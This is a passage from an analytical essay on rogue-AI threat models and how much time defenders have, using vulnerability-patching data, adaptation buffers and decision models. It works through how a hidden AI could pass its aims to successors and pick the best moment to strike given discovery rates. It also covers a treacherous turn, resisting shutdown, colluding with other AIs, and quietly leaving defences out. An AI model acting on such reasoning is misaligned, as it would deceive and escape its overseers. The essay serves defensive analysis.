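Acceleration also gives defenders less time to discover the AI. Suppose an AI needs the laboratory's software to become a thousand times better, and the first doubling again takes a month. With r at 0.7, this takes 53 months, and at a discovery rate of 0.05 the AI has about a 7% chance of staying hidden throughout. With r at 3, it takes 2.7 months, and the chance rises to 87%. Even at a discovery rate of 0.6, which corresponds to the seven-week delay in OpenAI's July incident, the chance with r at 3 is 20%.

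The AI still has to get its aims into each successor. Training could accidentally remove them, or developers could notice the attempt. If there is a 20% risk of either in each generation, the AI has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding through five generations. Eth and Davidson recommend that developers set up internal monitoring and ways to prevent an AI from planting its aims in its successors before AI progress passes an agreed speed. These measures matter more as self-improvement gets faster, because people have less time to inspect each generation.

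This is the clearest case of self-improvement reversing Clausewitz's premise, because the defenders use the time to make the attacker stronger. The rogue AI can do its assigned work and wait. As long as it stays undiscovered and its aims survive, every improvement the laboratory makes may also strengthen it.

### A rogue AI facing laboratories that have paused

How much a pause by the laboratories helps a rogue AI outside them depends mainly on how much hardware the AI has. If λ is 0.5 and r is 1, the AI improves its software at a constant pace. If the laboratories' software would have doubled every month without the pause, an AI with a thousandth of a laboratory's computing power would improve its software by only about 14% in six months. It would need about 26 years to make up for its smaller hardware with better software.

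An AI with a tenth of the laboratory's computing power improves its software almost fourfold in the same six months and catches up with the laboratory after ten and a half months. A long pause could therefore reverse Clausewitz's premise that time favours the defender, if the AI already has a lot of hardware. A smaller AI poses more danger by stealing machines than by improving its software. If it can double its hardware every two months, it will have eight times as much after six months without doing any research.

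The effect of a pause also depends on what the laboratories stop doing. Eth and Davidson point out that if developers stop adding hardware but let AI continue its research, software could keep improving for a year or so at roughly today's overall pace. Such a pause would do little to hold back a rogue AI inside the laboratory. If the laboratories also stop AI research and training, a rogue AI inside one has no successors to pass its aims to, and people have more time to find it. The same pause can therefore help the defenders against an AI inside a laboratory but hurt them against one outside, and they may not know which they face.

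## What defenders with AI gain while they wait

Defenders gain from more computers and better AI only after using them to protect the systems that a rogue AI might attack. That can take hours for a browser company releasing a fix, or years for a country fitting air filters in its buildings. Computer security has the best data on these delays, because companies publish the dates of their fixes and often the dates of attacks.

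### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Before developers can fix a flaw in a program, somebody has to find it and confirm that it is real. The developers then write and test the fix, called a patch. Each machine that runs the program stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch.

AI speeds up some of these steps far more than others. Suppose finding a flaw takes 60 days, confirming it 10, writing the patch 14, testing it 10 and installing it 30, for a total of 124 days. If AI finds the flaw in one day, the total falls to 65. If AI makes every step except installation ten times faster, the total is still about 39 days, and installation takes up three-quarters of it. Only the 14 days for writing the patch is a measured figure, which Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports as the average for serious flaws that the company's Mythos model found.

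Large companies already find and repair flaws much faster than they used to. Microsoft fixed about 100 a month on average in 2025. It fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft credits AI for the increase, but Hackaday notes that its customers' administrators still have to test and install the patches. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu operating system, now saves time by letting paying customers install AI-written patches before its own engineers have finished checking them, which moves some of the testing to those customers.

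Administrators can at least patch the most urgent flaws first. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers had used. This shortcut might be less safe against a rogue AI, because with enough copies it could have time to exploit flaws that human criminals ignore.

### How quickly attackers use a patch

A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the new version of a program with the old one to find the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), a report by Google and its security company Mandiant found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack.

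How much damage this does depends on how fast people install patches. If half of the remaining machines install a patch every H days, the share still open after x days is

2^(−x/H).

Suppose H is 30 days. An attacker who needs 30 days to build an attack finds half the machines still open, but one who needs a single day finds 98% open. To bring that back down to half, the defenders would have to cut H to one day, speeding up installation by the same factor of thirty as the attack.

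Some attacks begin before a patch exists. Help Net Security reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group used a flaw in VMware's vCenter software for more than two months before the company released a patch. In such cases, finding the flaw sooner would help more than installing the patch sooner.

In November 2026, the research firm Calif announced a flaw in Java early because the details had leaked, and the developers published fixes the same afternoon. But Java runs inside a huge number of other programs, and Hackaday notes that it must be replaced in each one. Replacing all the old copies will probably take much longer than writing the patch did.

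An incident a month earlier shows how much time defenders can waste when they don't know about a weakness. The Indian company eMudhra had used secret keys that were tiny numbers, one of them 4, to vouch for the identity of websites. Anyone could have worked out the keys from public information since April 2025, but the browser companies had no reason to act until a researcher reported the problem about a year and a half later, in October 2026. Chrome then blocked the affected certificates within two hours and Mozilla within three. Hackaday expects software other than browsers to stay exposed for much longer.

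### Giving defenders the stronger model first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, before any public release. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before attackers had models as good. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June.

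The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several told Anthropic they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects, which had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

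The May figures came too early to say much about the repair rate, since developers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But the record still looked poor in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 possible flaws and only 217 fixes. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

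At 15 fixes every eight weeks, clearing the list would take almost four centuries. That is hard to believe, and the ledger probably misses many repairs. VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws, has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The ledger also leaves out the partners' repairs to their own software. Still, part of the delay is real, and some reports waste maintainers' time. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all as minor flaws.

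Companies can repair their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers and a disclosure process. Organising repairs better may therefore help defenders more than a better model would.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) distrusts the programme's figures and complains that Anthropic withholds the details. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers may already have had similar tools, and early access gave the defenders less of a lead than Anthropic claims.

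Attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws by November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the discoveries were less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. But the number would also be this low if the patches had arrived in time, so we can't judge from it whether early access worked.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, which tries to give trusted defenders abilities that the general public doesn't have. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company planned to use Daybreak to offer wider access with looser restrictions.

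### The adaptation buffer

Early access is valuable only while attackers lack an equivalent model. Toner explains why this period is limited in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Although the best models cost more and more to train, reaching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner calls the gap between the leading models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, because society can use it to prepare for abilities it knows are coming. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had earlier urged this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that controlling who has AI gets harder as the number of developers grows.

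Defenders now have only months before open-weight models match today's leading ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they trailed by about four months overall. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute warns that defenders therefore have less time to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that open models are much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

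The gap may be wider for the hardest skills. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on developing attacks from known flaws in Chrome. It did better than the earlier open model GLM-5.2 but, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, remained well behind the leading American models. A single figure for the buffer can therefore understate it for the most dangerous attacks and overstate it for simpler ones.

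The size of the defenders' advantage during the buffer depends on how fast the models improve as well as on how many months the buffer lasts. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. Its later results were above that trend, so the table also includes a doubling time of four months. It shows how many times longer the leading models' tasks would be than those of a model that trails them.

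| Doubling time | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 10 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.7 |

When AI progress speeds up, defenders can keep the same lead in ability with a shorter buffer. A model that trails by five months when abilities double every four months is as far behind as one that trails by ten months when they double every eight. But defenders then have only half as much time to install patches. The shorter buffer therefore hurts defenders who depend on slow repairs more than those who can use the latest model directly.

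The repair process may use up much of the buffer. If a developer takes the customary 90 days to produce a patch, users have only about a month of a four-month buffer left to install it. After that, attackers can use an open-weight model that finds similar flaws by itself.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of dangerous abilities, and researchers can get better at forecasting them. She thinks, for example, that trials had already given a clear warning that AI would help novices produce known pathogens. If such trials gave six months' notice, a buffer of four to seven months would become ten to thirteen.

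These figures apply to a rogue AI only if it is built on a widely available model. One that escapes from a leading laboratory already has the latest abilities, so the defenders get no buffer beyond any warning from the forecasts. Toner limits the argument to people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against machines more capable than we are, because nobody has experience with that problem.

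### Time and numbers in cyber attacks

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. One argument for the defenders is that an attack takes time. An attacker has to study the target, get in, gain further access and move to the systems that matter, often in that order. If any step stays slow, speeding up the others doesn't help much. But an attack that takes days instead of months gives defenders less warning, and Lohn points out that this could help attackers even if AI speeds up defence by more.

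Defenders also far outnumber attackers, and when one discovers a new method of attack, security software can quickly share it with the rest. Attackers who share their methods risk informing defenders too. Copies of a rogue AI might avoid that risk by sharing information privately, though OpenAI's agents left records when they did so in the July 2026 incident.

But attackers need to succeed only once. Lohn imagines a defending AI that blocks a million methods of attack and a weaker attacking AI that finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand isn't among the million, the attacker has a way in. The chance of this depends on what share of all possible methods the defender has blocked. If it has blocked 99.9% and the attacker draws its thousand at random, there is a 37% chance that all thousand are blocked. If it has blocked 99%, that chance is about 1 in 23,000.

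The draws may not be random, though. Lohn also considers the possibility that the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, in which case an attacker with the weaker AI would find no flaws that the defender had missed. There is some evidence that different searchers find the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, have seen several cases in which a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Hackaday reports that they now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. But overlap also makes it more dangerous for defenders to leave a flaw unrepaired after finding it.

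Attackers can also wait to strike until a new flaw becomes public or the target is weak. Lohn thinks faster AI might still help defenders more here, because attackers already move quickly, while much of the delay in installing patches is avoidable.

Whether defenders can avoid it depends partly on their own rules. They can't restart a hospital's computers whenever they like, and a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. So managers want to approve changes, and Lohn concludes that when their approval is the slowest step, faster technology benefits attackers more. He suggests authorising staff in advance to act, but accepts that some delays will remain because removing them would create other risks.

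### Would the defenders' AI keep up?

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes AI systems that become superhuman within a few years and, in one ending, kill almost everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform, objects in *My response to AI 2027* that the leading AI gains enormous power while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors and filters in buildings by then.

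Buterin is especially optimistic about software. He expects that developers with good enough AI will eventually find every serious flaw before they release a program. He thinks attackers might find many flaws in the short term if they alone had the best tools, but defenders would win in the end if the tools were openly available. He acknowledges that most experts are less optimistic. The Glasswing results support his view on finding flaws, but they give less reason to expect quick repairs to old software.

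He also doesn't think defenders need complete protection to succeed. If an attack is likely to fail even partly, an AI that already holds a powerful position may decide not to risk attacking. This argument is weaker for an AI that expects its developers to shut it down anyway, since it has little to lose.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that a six-month lead would probably be too much for the defenders to overcome. The leading AI could think of an attack they hadn't considered or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would still need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that building one would set that company back more than three months.

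Tom Davidson replies in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that six months seems fine, because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. The disagreement is partly about what the attacker needs. If it needs factories and robots, its opponents have time to catch up, but they may not if it can succeed with software or a pathogen.

The value of a six-month lead also depends on how fast AI improves. If abilities double every four months, the leader is 2.8 times as capable as a rival six months behind. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin describes the worst case as a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, which lets the leader find the remaining improvements before anyone else. His argument is therefore strongest if progress is fairly gradual, and he says it becomes more convincing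 the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive.

### Whether defence has to succeed everywhere

A defender who keeps up overall may still lose in one area, and one such loss could be enough for a takeover. otto.barten and Martin call this the single domain theorem. They think attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, and they are unsure about large-scale manipulation. They describe all these judgements as speculative.

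The theorem matters because the defenders' chances of holding separate domains multiply. If an attacker could win outright in any of five domains, and the defenders have a 95% chance of holding each, their chance of holding all five is only 77%. To reach 95% overall, they need about 99% in each.

Several layers of defence within one domain work in the opposite way. If each of three layers misses a fifth of attacks and the layers fail independently, fewer than 1% of attacks get through all three. otto.barten and Martin illustrate this with an invented AI that passes its developer's safety tests and then secretly copies itself. Network monitors detect unusual traffic, and a separate system detects that the AI is using too much computing power, so people can isolate it in time. The second and third layers succeed because they don't rely on the safety tests that failed.

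Buterin doesn't dispute that a rogue AI would need only one decisive victory, but he doubts that a single attack, such as a biological weapon, would be decisive if people had prepared for it. He therefore thinks partial protection in each domain can achieve a lot, on three conditions. Local authorities must control physical security without all depending on the leading AI, that AI must not be able to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. Meeting the first condition is a political choice, and governments could easily fail to meet it by all buying their security systems from the same company.

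### Defences that take longer to build

Defence against disease shows how much defenders can gain from preparation. Buterin suggests that better air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce it by a factor of 18. If each carrier would otherwise infect 15 people, each would then infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. Without the testing, the factor is only 6, so each carrier would infect 2.5 people and the disease would keep spreading. A country with only two of the three measures may therefore still have an epidemic. These figures are rough guesses for technologies that few people have yet.

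Vaccines take longer to develop than the current adaptation buffer of four to seven months. Covid-19 vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, but regulators first authorised well-tested ones in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Toner therefore recommends work that can begin before anyone knows which pathogen to expect, such as vaccines that work against many flu viruses and factories that can quickly switch to a new product.

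Protective equipment is technically simpler, but somebody has to make it in advance. If a country wants reusable masks for 20 million essential workers and its factories can make a million a month, it needs 20 months. If it starts only when the buffer opens, it will have four to seven million masks by the time the buffer ends. An existing stockpile protects workers from the first day of an outbreak, whatever the pathogen.

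Some connected devices stay in service for 20 years. If owners replace a twentieth of these devices each year, and a flaw can be removed only by replacing the device, fewer than 3% of the flawed devices will be gone after seven months. Better AI can help the manufacturer protect future devices, but it doesn't help those already installed unless someone can update or disconnect them.

Government purchasing can also waste an AI advantage. An agency that takes a year to approve a product will start using it when it is already a year old. If AI capabilities double every four months, the agency's AI will then be an eighth as capable as the latest model. Lohn suggests that officials could approve a whole product line, so that new versions don't need separate approval.

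All this assumes that people will use the time. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, doubts that they will. He asks why nobody saw that chatbots can encourage delusions and built an AI to talk people out of them before the first cases appeared. He also notes that even the Covid-19 pandemic didn't lead to massive investment in preventing the next one. If defenders don't use the time, they gain much less from waiting than their resources would suggest.

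### If the defending AIs share the flaw

Buterin wants people to have loyal AI systems that protect them from manipulation by a stronger AI. Kokotajlo points out that in the ending where humanity dies, nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. It is a mistake to count the defending AIs as part of the defence if they share the rogue AI's hidden aims or would side with it when it matters.

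As with the rogue AI inside a laboratory, making the defenders' AI stronger can then weaken their position. A short formula shows how small the disloyal share must be for stronger AI to help them. Let H be the part of the defenders' strength that doesn't depend on AI, M the strength of the AI systems they use, and d the share of M that would side with the rogue AI. If R is the rogue AI's own strength, the defenders' relative strength is

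(H + (1 − d)·M) / (R + d·M).

Let H be 1,000, M be 100 and R be 1. If 1% of the defenders' AI is disloyal and all of their AI becomes a hundred times stronger, their advantage falls from about 550:1 to 108:1. If half is disloyal, their advantage falls to 1.2:1.

More defensive AI improves the ratio only if d is below R/(R + H), which is about 0.1% in this example. The threshold is so low because the rogue AI starts with almost nothing, so even a few disloyal systems add a lot to its strength. The defenders can still stay far ahead while the ratio falls. With 1% disloyal, their advantage never drops below 99 to 1, however much AI they add. They are in much greater danger if the disloyal share is large.

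It could be large because AI systems are often copies of each other. If every defender uses the same model, either almost all of the copies have the flaw or almost none do. Using models from several developers reduces that danger if their failures are independent. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of producing a disloyal model, the chance that all ten do is then one in ten billion. But Abram Demski, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, expects even hundreds of companies to train their models with similar methods and data, so a flaw in one could appear in many. In the extreme case where one shared mistake causes all the failures, the chance that all ten models are disloyal is 10%.

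Different aims may not stop the AIs from cooperating either. Lukas Finnveden, in the same discussion, thinks several disloyal superintelligent systems would probably cooperate against humanity and divide what they won. Another commenter, GideonF, suggests that one of them might get a better deal by helping humanity against the others in return for, say, 80% of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis answers that people couldn't enforce such a deal, since a superintelligent AI could betray them once it no longer needed them. This is all speculation about systems that don't exist yet, but it means defenders can't assume their AIs will watch each other just because they come from rival companies.

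A disloyal AI could weaken the defence without attacking anyone, by failing to invent the one device that would stop a takeover or by designing a poor version. Davidson suggests asking both the AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defences, and becoming suspicious if the AI misses a good idea that the experts found. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what such an omission meant, because there are many innocent reasons for leaving an idea out. Finnveden thinks the test could work if a company's whole staff took it seriously. The test can't catch the AI leaving out a defence that the experts also missed, so it probably becomes less useful as the AI overtakes them.

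Loyal AI systems can also end up working for the attacker. In a prompt injection attack, hidden instructions in a web page or an email hijack an AI agent. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities found that, in three out of four tests, agents became easier to hijack after training on a larger collection of such attacks. Lohn notes that AI systems tend to be open to the same kinds of manipulation, so an attack that works against one defending AI may work against many. A rogue AI could therefore gain from the growth of defending AI systems even if it shares none of their aims.

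Defences that contain no AI don't have this problem. A rogue AI can't turn a stock of masks or an air filter against the defenders, and a hacker can't take over a paper ballot or a manual control. These defences add to H without changing the rogue AI's side of the formula. They also tend to take the longest to put in place, so defenders who don't start until they have reason to distrust their AI probably won't have them ready in time.

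## When a rogue AI, or those facing it, would rather act than wait

How long the defenders have to prepare depends partly on when the rogue AI decides to strike. An early strike gives them less time, but the AI is also weaker then.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known account of a patient AI is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, the AI cooperates while it is weak, and may cooperate better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to win, it attacks without warning.

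While its developers can still switch it off, an AI with hostile aims has as much reason to behave well as one with friendly aims. Developers can therefore learn little from years of good behaviour in a closed test environment.

Waiting makes sense for a rogue AI only if it, or something that shares its aims, will still exist when its chances are good enough. Bostrom noted that an AI might not mind its own termination if it expected the developers to build a successor with similar aims. An AI that expects a successor with different aims has a reason to act before the developers replace it.

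### An AI that expects a replacement

Developers often replace a model within months. otto.barten and Martin credit Toby Ord with the remark that a model facing replacement may have to go rogue "as soon as it has any chance of beating us". They don't say where he made it. It appears to come from a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, but in that interview it is the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, who says nearly the same words. Wiblin was imagining a model with somewhat random aims that would soon be overtaken by stronger models with other aims, so it couldn't wait until people put it in charge of the military. He called the argument speculative.

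Ord agreed with him. He said the older arguments for patience assumed the AI could wait a long time and remain the same coherent entity. He also thought a model with only weeks left might attempt something smaller than world domination, such as taking over the laboratory for a fortnight to give itself a higher reward.

otto.barten and Martin think early attempts are plausible even without the threat of replacement. An AI might have a limited goal that doesn't require it to defeat everyone, or it might simply misjudge its chances.

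A model that helps build its successor has less reason to hurry, since it may be able to pass on its aims. The pressure to act early is therefore strongest for models that don't help train their successors.

### The best moment to strike

A simple rule shows how these pressures combine. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the AI makes it after t months, and let *h* be the discovery rate. Suppose victory is worth 1 to the AI, while discovery and a failed attempt are both worth nothing. The AI stays hidden for t months with probability e^(−h·t), so a plan to strike at that time is worth

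e^(−h·t) × p(t).

To find the best time, differentiate this. The result is e^(−h·t) × (p′(t) − h·p(t)), where p′(t) is how fast the chance of success is rising. Waiting pays as long as this is positive, which means as long as

p′(t)/p(t) > h.

So the AI waits while its chance of success grows by a larger percentage each month than its monthly risk of discovery.

Suppose the chance of success starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month. Then p′/p is 1/t, and the AI strikes after 1/*h* months.

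| Discovery rate per month | Month of the attempt | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Chance of success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20% | 7% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10% | 4% |

Better detection therefore leads the AI to strike earlier, when it is weaker. In this example it doesn't make attempts rarer, because the AI has a 37% chance of staying hidden until it strikes, however good detection is. The defenders still benefit because the AI wins less often, but they must be ready sooner.

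A replacement date works as a deadline. If the developers will retire the AI after six months, it strikes at 6%, whether *h* is 0.02 or 0.05.

The AI is much more patient if its chances of success grow by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. Suppose they start very low, double every four months at first, and then level off towards 100% along an S-shaped curve. The growth rate p′/p is then about 0.17 × (1 − p). With *h* at 0.05, the AI waits until it has a 71% chance of success, and with *h* at 0.02 it waits for 88%. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Fast self-improvement could produce growth of this kind, so it might also deprive people of early, failed attempts that would alert them to the danger. According to the summary of Ord's 2026 interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he worries that rapid progress could leave society without warning shots,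 whereas with cars and guns people met weaker versions first.

It isn't clear how much people would learn from a failed attempt. Wiblin suggested in the earlier interview that even an attempt with a one-in-10,000 chance of success could change attitudes, if investigators found the AI's reasoning in its logs. Ord was less sure. He thought people might find a feeble attempt endearing, as if a toddler had tried to deceive them, or might conclude that safeguards that had worked once always would. He expected the strongest reaction to a frightening attempt that could have succeeded. By the rule above, better detection makes such attempts less common, so the defenders may have to take weak attempts seriously without first being frightened by a stronger one.

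### What the AI could gain by cooperating

So far, the AI gets nothing unless it wins. Suppose instead that cooperating gives it something it values each month, such as computing time for its own projects. Let this be worth *b* a month, and suppose it loses this income if it strikes. It now waits as long as

p′(t) + b > h·p(t).

With *h* at 0.05, *b* at 0.01 and the chance of success again rising by one percentage point a month, the AI waits until that chance reaches 40%, instead of 20%, before it strikes. An attempt would then be more dangerous, but the AI has only a 14% chance of staying hidden for the 40 months it needs, so its overall chance of winning falls from 7.4% to 5.4%.

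Developers could also make discovery less bad for the AI, for example by promising to store its weights instead of deleting them. If the AI values storage at 0.1 and would get nothing after a failed attempt, it waits until its chance of success is 30%. This also lowers its overall chance of winning, because striking at 20% would have maximised that chance.

A good enough offer might persuade the AI to abandon its plan. At the start, with *h* at 0.05 and no income from cooperating, the plan is worth 7.4% of a victory, so the AI should accept anything it values more than that. The plan is worth 12% after ten months in hiding and 20% after twenty, so the offer has to be larger the longer the AI stays hidden. Since the defenders can't negotiate with an AI they haven't found, they would have to make a standing offer to any model that came forward.

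The AI also has to believe the offer. If it values the promised terms at 25% of a victory but sees only a 30% chance that the developers will keep their word, the offer is worth 7.5% of a victory to it. That barely exceeds the value of its plan at the start, and a month later the plan would be worth more.

Overconfidence matters more when the AI has been offered terms, because an AI that overestimates its chances may reject terms it ought to accept. But if it has nothing to gain by cooperating and always thinks its chances are twice as good as they are, it strikes at the same time as it would with an accurate estimate, because the factor of two cancels out of p′/p.

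### A model in which the AI never waits for better odds

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a self-interested AI would seize control instead of letting people keep the power to shut it down. In his model, the AI earns a reward, here set to 1, for every time step in which it is running. It values a reward one step later at γ times a reward now, so an AI with γ close to 1 is far-sighted. If it cooperates, people shut it down for good with probability *s* at each step. If it confronts them, it loses C and one step's reward, but afterwards it runs forever.

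Cooperating is worth

1 / (1 − γ(1 − s)),

and confronting is worth

γ/(1 − γ) − C.

The AI confronts people if C is less than γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)). With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, that is 99 − 50.25, or 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a small per-step risk. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it would give up only 3.74 steps' worth. With γ at 0.5 and a 50% chance, it wouldn't confront people even if C were zero, because it cares too little about the future.

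In this model the AI gets no more after a takeover than before, so its only motive is to avoid shutdown. If *s* is zero, it has no reason to act. An AI that wanted control over more computers or people could have a reason to act even if nobody threatened it, so Saklakov's threshold probably understates the danger from AIs with such aims.

Saklakov also assumes that confrontation always succeeds and has a fixed cost. If confrontation is worthwhile, the AI should then act at once, since delay only adds risk. He acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting could improve the AI's chances or reduce the cost. But Bostrom's AI waits only because of that possibility, so the model can't show whether that AI would be patient.

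Suppose the AI succeeds only with probability *q*, gets nothing afterwards if it fails, and loses C either way. With γ at 0.99, the chance of shutdown *s* at 1% and C at 10, confronting beats permanent cooperation only if 99*q* − 10 is more than 50.25, so *q* must exceed 61%. If *s* rises to 5%, *q* need only exceed 27%. As in the rule for the moment to strike, a greater risk of being stopped makes the AI accept a lower chance of success.

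Saklakov then lets people choose too. They can trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain by fighting people who trust it, and they know this, they shut it down, so there is no stable peace. If it would lose by fighting them, trust and cooperation can last, but the game also has an outcome in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

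The conclusion that peace is impossible depends on both sides knowing each other's incentives. People will go on trusting a hidden AI if they don't suspect it, and they may shut down a harmless one by mistake. Saklakov himself argues that checking the incentives of a large AI system could take more computation than anyone can perform. His result for friendly AI is also nearly true by definition, since he represents friendliness as a penalty so large that fighting is never worthwhile.

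His most general claim, that an AI with almost any goal would try to avoid shutdown, relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues about goals drawn at random. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so the theorem is better evidence that avoiding shutdown is often useful than that a trained model will try to do it.

### Preventive war and promises that nobody can enforce

Clausewitz's small state attacks because its position gets worse every year. Yet war kills people and uses up money on both sides, so the two states should be able to agree on roughly the terms a war would produce without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why they sometimes can't. One of his explanations is that a rising state may promise to be generous, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore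 attack even if it doesn't expect its rival ever to attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

Suppose two states dispute a province that will yield 10 a year for ten years. A war would settle who owns it and cost each side 10. One state is declining but has a 70% chance of winning today, so a war now is worth 60 to it and 20 to its rival. Both would do better if they split the yield 70 to 30 and kept to that split.

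Now suppose the declining state's chance of winning will drop to 30% next year. Its rival will then need to offer only what a war at those odds would be worth, which is 30% of the remaining 90, minus 10, or 17. Even if the rival gives up all of this year's yield, peace is worth only 27 to the declining state, so it fights now. It would accept peace only if it expected its chance to stay above about 67%.

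In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argued that several seemingly unrelated causes of war share the same mechanism. Bargaining breaks down when a shift in power is large and rapid relative to what the two sides would gain by not fighting. If the shift is slow, they can adjust the terms as it happens.

In a contest between an AI and its developers, either side could be the one growing weaker relative to the other, and neither can easily reassure the other. The AI can't prove that it will stay cooperative when it is stronger, and the developers can't prove that they won't delete it once it has given up its means of resistance.

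The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He thinks bargains between people and AI systems would fail more easily than bargains between states. AI abilities are hard to measure, so each side could misjudge the other's strength, and those abilities may grow in sudden jumps. People and AI systems would also lack the recognised limits, such as borders, that help states contain their conflicts. Among other remedies, he proposes better measurement and a cap on how fast AI abilities grow. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property, so that they could gain from trade and have something to lose by fighting.

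The comparison with states has weaknesses. Developers can try to change a model's aims by retraining it, an option states don't have with their rivals. Successful retraining would remove the reason for conflict, though the prospect of it may be what a rogue AI wants to escape. States also know that their rivals exist. A hidden AI would have to reveal itself to negotiate, and so lose its main advantage.

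Legal rights would probably restrain an AI only as long as it needed people's cooperation. Under the rule above, a small income from cooperating delays the attempt without preventing it. Rights could also let the AI lawfully collect money and computers that it would later use in an attack. The proposal therefore looks most useful for AIs that are not much stronger than the people they deal with, and whose abilities are growing slowly enough for the courts to keep up.

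### When a pause helps the defenders

Developers who find a rogue AI on their own computers have strong reason to stop it at once. The choice is harder when they only suspect a rogue AI, or when one may exist in somebody else's data centre. They can keep improving their own AI and use it for defence, or pause that work and spend the time on security.

A pause helps the defenders if it slows the rogue AI's growth more than theirs. Suppose that without a pause the defenders' strength doubles every eight months and the rogue AI's every four. During a pause, the defenders get no new models to work with, so their strength doubles only every twelve months. A rogue AI that depends on the laboratory's progress stops growing, while one that steals machines elsewhere still doubles its strength every four months. The table shows the ratio of the defenders' strength to the rogue AI's after a year, if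 it starts at 1.

| Where the rogue AI gets its strength | Without a pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| From the laboratory's own progress | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| From stolen machines elsewhere | 0.35 | 0.25 |

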